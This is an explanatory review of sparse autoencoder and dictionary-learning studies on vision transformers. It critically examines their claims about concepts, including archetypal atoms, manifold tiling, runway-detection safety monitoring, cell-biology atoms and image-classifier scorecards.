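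The linear representation hypothesis predicts nearly perpendicular atoms. For comparison, Fel and colleagues ran a six-hour computation to arrange 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions with the smallest coherence they could reach, 0.066. At that coherence, codes are guaranteed to be unique if they use at most eight atoms per token. The learned dictionary is far from this arrangement. Most pairs of its atoms are close to perpendicular, but it has more very similar pairs than a set of random directions would. Its singular values, which measure how much of the dictionary lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, also fall off quickly, so the atoms are concentrated along some of these directions and barely extend along others.

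The archetypal constraint could explain both results. Averages of real tokens are unlikely to point in random directions, because real tokens have a good deal in common. The much lower stable rank of archetypal dictionaries in the experiments with 2,000 atoms supports this explanation. A crowded dictionary is therefore weak evidence about DINOv2 until someone repeats the analysis without the constraint. Fel and colleagues also mention a cause unrelated to concepts, which is that an algorithm that minimises squared error will place more atoms along some directions if the embeddings vary more along them.

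The dictionary contains pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions and represent opposites, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. The constraint is a less likely cause of these pairs, because averaging draws atoms together. As in other SAEs, the pairs substitute for negative weights, so they are consistent with a model that stores concepts as signed directions, even though they raise the dictionary's coherence.

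Three atoms were active across the entire dataset, at fairly low strength. They mark whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The researchers also studied position without using the dictionary, by training linear classifiers to predict a token's position at every layer. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to layer 8 and then collapsed, while the subspace that encodes position shrank to two dimensions. The last layers appear to keep rough horizontal and vertical coordinates in every patch token. This dense feature is an exception to the assumption that each concept is rarely active.

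Atoms that are often active together might also be expected to point in similar directions. The correlation between joint activity and similarity was only 0.28, which explains 8% of the variation, and even this may partly reflect the method. Fel and colleagues point to an identity that holds for any reconstruction DX:

$$\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(D^\top D)_{ij}=\|DX\|_F^2 .$$

The left side multiplies the joint activity of every pair of atoms by their similarity and sums the results, and the right side is always positive. But the sum includes each atom paired with itself, so it would be positive even if joint activity and similarity were unrelated across different atoms. The identity is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the 0.28.

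### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues also looked at tokens without a dictionary. When they coloured each patch of an image by its first three principal components, the colours changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their outlines. The smoothness remained after they removed the directions that encode position. They suspected that tokens lie between a limited number of landmarks, which they call archetypes, and proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It divides the archetypes a_j into groups T_i and describes a token as

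$$y=\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in T_i} z_{ij}\,a_j,\qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\in T_i}z_{ij}=1 ,$$

where S contains only a few of the groups. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the token is the sum of these averages.

Suppose a group for animals has the archetypes fox at (0, 0) and rabbit at (4, 0), and a group for colours has white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 3). A token that is 75% rabbit and 50% brown lies at (3, 1.5). The possible mixtures fill a 4 by 3 rectangle. This rectangle is a Minkowski sum, the set made by adding every point of one shape to every point of another.

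Under this hypothesis, a concept is a region around an archetype. A token represents "rabbit" most strongly at the rabbit archetype, whereas the linear hypothesis sets no upper limit on an atom's weight. Pushing a token past the archetype would take it out of the region the model uses, which could explain why very strong steering often stops working. The linear hypothesis can also explain this if weights in real images stay within a limited range.

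One inspiration is Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which models human concepts as convex regions in spaces with dimensions such as colour or weight. Convex means that if two objects belong to a category, everything between them does as well. Prototypes are focal points of these regions.

The other argument comes from the design of transformers. An attention head computes one value vector per token and returns a weighted average of them, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Each head's output then goes through a linear map, which preserves weighted averages, and the layer adds the results, so the total is a sum of weighted averages, one per head.

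This proof is correct but doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The value vectors come from the tokens of the current image, so every image has its own archetypes, while the hypothesis requires a fixed set for all images. Each layer also adds its input back and applies an MLP, so its output isn't simply a weighted average of value vectors. The proof also holds for any attention weights, including those of an untrained model, so it gives no reason to expect the groups to correspond to animals or colours.

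### Three tests of the hypothesis

Fel and colleagues describe their tests on DINOv2 as preliminary, and none of them separates the new hypothesis from the linear one.

They drew straight lines between pairs of tokens and found that the lines soon moved away from all real tokens, while paths that stepped from neighbour to neighbour stayed close. The paths stay close by construction, since they run through real tokens. The result for straight lines doesn't favour the hypothesis either. A sum of convex regions is convex, so if tokens filled it, the lines would stay among them. The lines move away only because each token uses a few groups, and sparse sums of directions have the same property. For example, the midpoint between two tokens with eight atoms each can need up to sixteen atoms.

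Next, the researchers described each image's tokens as weighted averages of a few archetypes fitted to that image. About ten archetypes matched the SAE's accuracy despite the stricter constraints, but the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their average, so PCA with nine components would fit each image at least as well. The result therefore shows that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions. A comparison with PCA would be more relevant because it would show how much the convex constraint reduces accuracy.

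Finally, the archetypes formed groups that were active together, as the hypothesis predicts. However, clustering tends to produce some visible groups in any such table, and the SAE's 32,000 atoms showed no clear groups in the same kind of analysis.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the embeddings of one layer don't determine the groups. In the example, a single group with four archetypes (white fox, brown fox, white rabbit and brown rabbit) fills the same rectangle as separate groups for animals and colours. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it. Their proof uses only the shape of the set, so how often different combinations occur might also favour one grouping, as sparsity does for linear dictionaries.

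A related result in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* supports the concern that archetypal atoms describe typical patches instead of single concepts. If every embedding is the sum of an animal part and a colour part, landmarks placed among the embeddings cannot lie close to either part alone. An average of embeddings can lie close to the animal part only if the colours cancel.

### Concepts that vary continuously

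A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly bent, inside a larger space. A concept such as hue may form one, because colours change gradually and return to where they began. Suppose a model stores hue as a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE can represent every point on the circle using four atoms in two opposite pairs, with one or two active at a time. It can also use twelve atoms that divide the circle into 30-degree sectors, with one active at a time. Every hue is then within 15 degrees of an atom, and the reconstruction explains about 98% of the squared length.

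In the second case, the top images for one atom would show red and those for the next would show orange. Viewers would find each atom coherent, but the boundaries between them would come from the SAE, and the model would have one continuous concept instead of twelve.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls the compact solution "capture" and the division into local pieces "tiling". Tests on the language model Llama-3.1-8B mostly found a mixture of the two, called "dilution", in which many partly redundant atoms cover the manifold. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the last digit, so they activated every ten years, while others responded to the decade. No SAE described a manifold with as few atoms as the manifold's dimensions would allow.

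This could explain some of the instability between training runs. If two runs each capture the hue circle with four atoms, one run's atoms might be rotated 45 degrees from the other's. Matched atoms would then have a cosine of only 0.71, although both runs describe the same circle. In Llama, the atoms of different SAEs aligned poorly, but the coordinates the SAEs gave to points on a known manifold aligned well.

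Tiling might also explain the weak link between similarity and joint activity in DINOv2. Atoms for neighbouring hues point in similar directions but rarely appear together, because one replaces the other. In Llama, the cosine between atoms failed to identify atoms on the same manifold, while a statistical model of which atoms activate or exclude each other did much better. Nobody has established that DINOv2's atoms behave this way, but an analysis that looks only for atoms active together would miss groups whose atoms replace one another.

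### Blocks of atoms

If concepts have several dimensions, a dictionary can use small groups of directions as its units. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained such dictionaries on DINOv3. Each unit is a block of b directions, and the encoder keeps the k blocks with the longest weight vectors. The weights in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The length of a block's weight vector indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which variant is present.

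Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so the researchers compared dictionaries by the number of bits needed to describe an embedding at a fixed accuracy. Many of those bits list the active units. Choosing 24 of 3,000 separate atoms takes about 198 bits, while choosing 8 of 1,000 blocks of three takes about 64. However, larger blocks need more numbers for their weights. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks beat single atoms at every dictionary size and sparsity. Even blocks with 16 directions used about three on average.

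The code length for single atoms is calculated as if every combination were equally likely. If certain atoms usually appear together, a better code could list them in fewer bits, and the advantage of blocks would shrink. A block that uses three dimensions could also hold three separate concepts that often occur together, rather than one continuous concept, just as an ordinary atom can combine a car with a road.

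In a more direct test, the researchers rendered twelve objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, under a sun at different directions and heights, and searched for blocks that changed with the sun's position. One block varied with the amount of light on the object and another with the amount of cast shadow, and the same two blocks did so for all twelve objects. This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from the objects it falls on. It is weaker evidence for blocks over single atoms, because the amount of light is a single number, and one well-placed atom might have varied with it too.

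## Uses in aviation, biology and image classification

Some uses of dictionary atoms may not require everything that the word "concept" implies. A warning light triggered by atoms only has to come on at the right time, whatever the atoms represent. But if an atom labelled "runway markings" also responds to motorways, its activity is not enough to show that a landing model relies on runway markings.

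### Finding the corners of a runway

In their aircraft landing study, Valentin and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-S to locate the four corners of a runway in a picture taken on approach. Software can then calculate the aircraft's position from the corners, but an error of more than two pixels may put that position off by hundreds of metres. The study responds to guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

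The output layer is very simple. For corner k, it computes the inner product of a learned vector w_k with every patch token z_p, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1 (a softmax), and takes the weighted average of the patch centres c_p:

$$(\hat u_k,\hat v_k)=\sum_p \alpha_{pk}\,c_p,\qquad \alpha_{pk}=\frac{e^{w_k^\top z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k^\top z_q}} .$$

This layer has only about 1,500 parameters, so almost all the processing must happen when the embeddings are computed. The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because a few difficult images had large errors.

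The researchers learned the dictionary from the CLS token and the four most heavily weighted patch tokens of each of 47,472 test images. K-SVD found 512 atoms that, with eight active per token, explained over 90% of the variance of such tokens. The researchers used the same atoms to code all 12 million patch tokens, most of which show background, but do not report how well the dictionary reconstructs them.

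### Content atoms and style atoms

The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. All four sources show runway approaches, but with different colours and textures. Valentin and colleagues measured how often each atom was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. An atom active on 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches has a ratio of 0.07, while one active on 20%, 1%, 1% and 2% has a ratio of 1.35. They called the half with the lowest ratios "content" and the other half "style".

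The top patches of some content atoms show threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizons, while those of some style atoms show rendering artefacts and ground textures. These are only illustrations, because the researchers partly hand-picked the atoms and an atom's top patches may not show all its uses.

They also estimated how much the output layer relies on each atom:

$$\text{reliance}_j=\|Wd_j\|\times \text{average of } |x_j| .$$

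The rows of W are the four vectors w_k, so the first factor is large if the atom points in a direction that the output layer uses. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total reliance.

Fifty percent is the wrong baseline for the 82% reliance on content atoms, because how often an atom is active affects both whether it counts as content and how much reliance it gets. Suppose one atom is active on 40% of patches and another on 2%, and both rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points between sources. The ratios of standard deviation to rate are 0.05 and 1, so the common atom counts as content and the rare one as style. If the atoms are otherwise alike, the common one also has 20 times the average weight and gets 95% of their combined reliance, although the output layer treats them identically. A better baseline would be the content atoms' share of the average weights alone. If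 that share is also about 82%, an output layer with random weights would get roughly the same result.

The formula also leaves out the softmax. An atom with equal weight on every patch raises all the inner products by the same amount, so it doesn't move the predicted corner, but it still counts fully towards reliance. The score might also be low for an atom that is active only at a runway corner and determines the prediction, because the average includes all the background patches.

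Valentin and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights, without DINOv2's pretraining, and the results give another reason for doubt. This model's median test error was much worse, at 3.2 pixels, but content atoms had 80% of the reliance, statistically indistinguishable from the pretrained model's 82%. They acknowledge that the measure cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

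The names "content" and "style" are uncertain too. The researchers note that an atom for clear skies counts as content if all four sources show mostly clear skies. They leave removing single atoms and comparing dictionaries across training runs to future work. The study therefore offers a procedure that a safety reviewer could follow, but doesn't yet show that the model ignores haze.

### Detecting unusable images

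The second part of the study needs less from the atoms. Valentin and colleagues averaged an image's patch tokens, using the output layer's own weights, and coded the result with eight atoms. A detector then computes the probability that the image is usable as

$$\hat p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big),\qquad b\le 0,\quad \beta_j\ge 0,$$

where a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With b = −3, an image with none of the relevant atoms has a probability of 5%. Two active atoms with β = 2 each raise it to 73%. Because no atom can lower the probability, the detector rejects an image only for lack of evidence. A penalty on the β values left 34 of the 512 atoms in use.

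The detector reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC) of 0.96. This means it would score a randomly chosen usable image higher than a randomly chosen unusable one about 96% of the time.

Detection was fairly easy because the unusable images were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the detector mostly had to tell a runway from its surroundings. An aircraft is more likely to need a warning when the runway is in view but fog, glare or unfamiliar markings cause the model to make errors. The study doesn't report whether images with low scores have larger errors, or whether an ordinary classifier on the same averaged embedding would do as well.

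Content atoms made up 78% of the selected atoms. This is weak support for the content label, because an atom active in only one source can help only with that source's images. The fit would therefore tend to select atoms common to all four sources even if they had no clear meaning.

### Cells under the microscope

*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna et al., 2025) studies microscope images of human cells, for which few ready concepts exist. Its vision transformers were masked autoencoders, trained on these images to fill in hidden patches. Each image has six channels that show different parts of the cell. No text was involved, so the researchers checked atoms against records of what had happened to the cells, such as which gene was disabled.

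Untreated cells differ, for instance in their stage of division, and a method that minimises squared error would use many atoms to represent those differences. The researchers therefore rescaled the embeddings so that untreated cells vary equally in every direction. Suppose untreated cells vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.5 along another, and a treatment shifts cells by 1 along the second. Before rescaling, the shift is small compared with the variation of 10. After rescaling, untreated cells vary by 1 in both directions and the shift is 2. The resulting atoms describe how treated cells differ from untreated ones, which is what a biologist wants to know, but they aren't a neutral list of what the model represents.

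The dictionary had 8,192 atoms, with at most 100 active per image. A variant of matching pursuit computes each code by picking five atoms at a time over 20 rounds, and gradient descent updates the atoms. Only 341 atoms were dead, compared with 8,026 in a TopK SAE trained on the same data. The new method's atoms also matched the labels better, but the SAE is a weak baseline because it had only 166 working atoms.

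An atom's selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label that activate it, minus the share of all other images that do. The table gives the number of atoms with a selectivity above 0.2 for at least one label, and the accuracy of linear probes on the original embeddings.

| Label | Number of labels | Probe accuracy | Selective atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
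| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Functional group of the disabled gene | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

Some of the 141 atoms in the siRNA row could have passed the test by chance. There are only about 71 images per silenced gene, so an atom active on a random half of all images would have roughly a one in three chance of passing the test for at least one of the 1,138 genes. Shuffling the labels would show how many atoms pass by chance. The 77 atoms for batches may track something real but unrelated to biology, such as a change in laboratory conditions between experiments.

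Donhauser and colleagues also compared their atoms with 964 expert-designed measurements computed with the program CellProfiler. For each silenced gene, the best atom was almost as selective as the best measurement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.71 across genes. The same genes therefore tended to be easy or hard to detect with both methods, although the methods may rely on different features of the cell. The comparison limited CellProfiler to about 100 active measurements per image, although it did best with about 300.

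### Checking an atom against known biology

The atom studied most closely was often active in images where the treatment had disabled genes for adherens junctions, the proteins that hold neighbouring cells together. Without these proteins, cells become small, round and isolated. The treatment doesn't work on every cell, so an image usually contains some normal ones, which are flat and reach towards their neighbours.

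An expert labelled all 124 cells in five images as affected or normal. The researchers compared these labels with a heatmap of the cosine similarity between the atom and each patch token. The heatmap was bright on all 93 affected cells and dark on 27 of the 31 normal ones. This is better evidence than a row of similar pictures because it tests a prediction about individual cells, which nobody had labelled during training. However, the test covers only one atom and five images that matched it strongly.

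The heatmap was brightest in rings around the affected cells, where a normal cell would have extended its internal skeleton. Other directions matched patches without cells, much like the "elsewhere" atoms in DINOv2.

The dictionary also lost information where it would have been most useful. Linear probes did nearly as well on the reconstructed embeddings as on the originals for cell types, batches and the five strong CRISPR treatments. They did much worse on the reconstructions than on the originals for the 1,138 silenced genes and the 39 functional groups, where the visible changes are subtle. Donhauser and colleagues don't know whether the method, the size of the models or a non-linear representation caused the loss.

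The researchers offer some indirect evidence that the model uses linear directions. The part of the network that reconstructs hidden patches receives only 512 of the larger model's 1,664 dimensions. Probes for genetic treatments performed as well on the remaining dimensions as on the whole token. They performed worse on the 512 dimensions used for reconstruction than on 512 random ones. The researchers infer that the model keeps abstract information for internal processing, although probes alone cannot show that later layers use it.

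Some atoms might also appear in a dictionary for an untrained network. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, tested whether embeddings of cell images place related genes close together. Vision transformers with random weights did about as well as several trained ones, and even a single layer of random filters was competitive. Two large masked autoencoders of the kind that Donhauser and colleagues used had about 1.5 times the recall, so training did help in their case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images, includes a model with random weights as a control for the effect of training.

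### Rediscovery and discovery

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could find patterns that nobody has named. Unknown patterns can't be scored, so they tested for known ones and kept the labels out of SAE training. The SAEs matched labelled objects and fish parts. For the test on everyday scenes, the researchers trained the SAE only on ImageNet images. They then used ADE20K's training images to choose the best atom for each class and its validation images to score that atom. Because the two sets are separate, an atom can't be chosen merely because it happens to fit the images used to score it.

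The November 2025 version of the study also compares model sizes and layers. The share of classes with a well-matched atom was 25% for the small DINOv3 model, 43% for the medium one and 45% for the large one. Within the large model, the share rose from 8% at layer 14 to 45% at layer 24, the last layer. Reconstruction error was also higher in larger models and later layers, so choosing the layer with the lowest error would have led to a poor layer for finding concepts.

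The same version shows that judging atoms by their top patches can be misleading. The 16 highest-ranked patches for a unit shared a label 80% of the time for k-means clusters and 81% for Matryoshka atoms, but k-means had a well-matched cluster for only 3% of the classes.

Rediscovering a known trait is also easier than discovering a new one because the researchers could use labels to pick the best of 16,384 atoms for each class. A biologist looking for an unknown trait would have to notice the right atom without labels. The researchers say only that Matryoshka SAEs tend to put the more interesting atoms first, and they call this anecdotal. They present the work as validating a tool and don't claim any new biological discovery.

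In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on DINOv2 embeddings of insect photographs and, for each species, kept the atoms that were more common in that species than in its genus. They drew boxes around the patches where these atoms were active and used the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to describe what the boxes contained. This produced 80,000 descriptions of body parts for 19,000 images.

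Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. With three images per prompt, descriptions guided by atoms averaged 3.91, compared with 3.15 when Qwen saw the images without boxes. The boxes seem to help, but they also shorten the descriptions. Qwen described the whole insect in a long list with many chances for error when it had no boxes, whereas a boxed description could be as short as "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" for a leg. A comparison with boxes around random parts of the insect would show how much the atoms contribute.

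These atoms are hardly a sparse code, since the best-rated SAE used about 690 of them for embeddings of length 768. They are used to mark places to look, and a place can be worth describing even if its atom has several meanings. It is less clear how useful the descriptions are for training. Fine-tuning the species classifier BioCLIP on them raised its accuracy on a separate insect dataset from 34.8% to 39.9%, but fine-tuning on the species names alone raised it to 39.6%.

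### Scorecards for an image classifier

In the insect study, a person can compare each description with the photo. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) has the harder goal of finding a rule simple enough for people to apply themselves. The method explains when a trained vision transformer assigns an image to a particular class. In the paper, an "atom" is a group of patch tokens that lie closest to the same learned vector, or prototype. Each token belongs to exactly one group, so the method is closer to k-means than to writing each token as a sparse sum of vectors.

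For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 16 slightly shifted copies of each image, which gives a fine grid of 56 by 56 tokens.
2. Assign every token to the nearest of 20 prototypes. Ten of these form the groups, and the other ten absorb irrelevant areas.
3. Adjust the prototypes so that a small network that sees only the group maps can predict the classifier's answer. A penalty favours compact groups.
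4. Fix the prototypes and replace the small network with a scorecard.

The scorecard's answer is yes if

$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf 1[a_k>m_k]\ \ge\ T,$$

where a_k is the share of the image that group k covers, m_k is the share it needs, p_k is its number of points, and T is the required total. All points are whole numbers. Here is the scorecard for "beagle", applied to a beagle and to a black dog of another breed. Tredowicz and colleagues named the groups after looking at them.

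| Group | Share needed | Points | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 0.64% | 5 | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 0.86% | 2 | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 4.82% | 2 | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 0.67% | 2 | 4.66% | 10.84% |
| Neck and back | 1.28% | 2 | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| Total, with 6 needed | | | 11 | 4 |

The beagle gets points for every group except the muzzle, while the black dog gets points only for its ears and back. Both answers agree with the classifier.

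Across 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the scorecards agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time, with equal weight given to the images it accepted and those it rejected. However, most of the rejected images were easy because they came from unrelated classes. Among rejected images from the five most similar classes, the scorecards gave the right answer for only 62%, and the beagle scorecards for 16%. Using cards that can also subtract points raised the beagle figure to 31%.

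A scorecard can agree with the classifier on ordinary photos without following its reasoning. When Tredowicz and colleagues replaced the pixels of groups that count towards the class, the classifier's score fell about twice as much as when they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere, so the groups do cover parts that matter. But when such an edit changed the classifier's answer, the small network from step 3 changed its answer in only 2 to 4% of cases, and the scorecards' answers rarely changed either. Repeated training produced only partly consistent groups. The school bus groups were nearly the same each time, while one run's muzzle group for beagles had no counterpart in another run.

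The researchers also tested whether people can use the scorecards. Thirty participants studied three of them, each with six solved examples but no class name, and then predicted the classifier's answers for 24 new photos. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the scorecards perfectly. The arithmetic was trivial, so most of the difficulty lay in recognising the groups and judging their size. The photos included many look-alikes, which makes the test harder than everyday use.

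### When the names have to be right

The runway detector works whether or not anyone examines its 34 atoms. The atoms must still predict unusable images on new flights, which engineers can test directly. Engineers can also keep the dictionary fixed, so the atoms need to be reproducible only if someone retrains the model and wants to reuse the old checks. The insect descriptions also require little of the atoms, provided that someone compares the descriptions with the photos.

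In biological discovery, an atom that reappears in every training run and predicts a treatment in new experiments is worth following up even if it is initially mislabeled, because laboratory work can correct the label. Researchers could waste months on an atom that depends on the random seed or the experimental batch.

The safety argument about content and style has no such later correction. A reviewer who approves the model because it relies on runway edges must be right about what those atoms respond to, which requires testing predictions on new images, and about whether the model uses them, which requires intervening on the model. The scorecards also depend on correct names. Someone who takes "top of the head" literally will give the black dog five extra points, for a total of nine, and wrongly predict that the classifier calls it a beagle.
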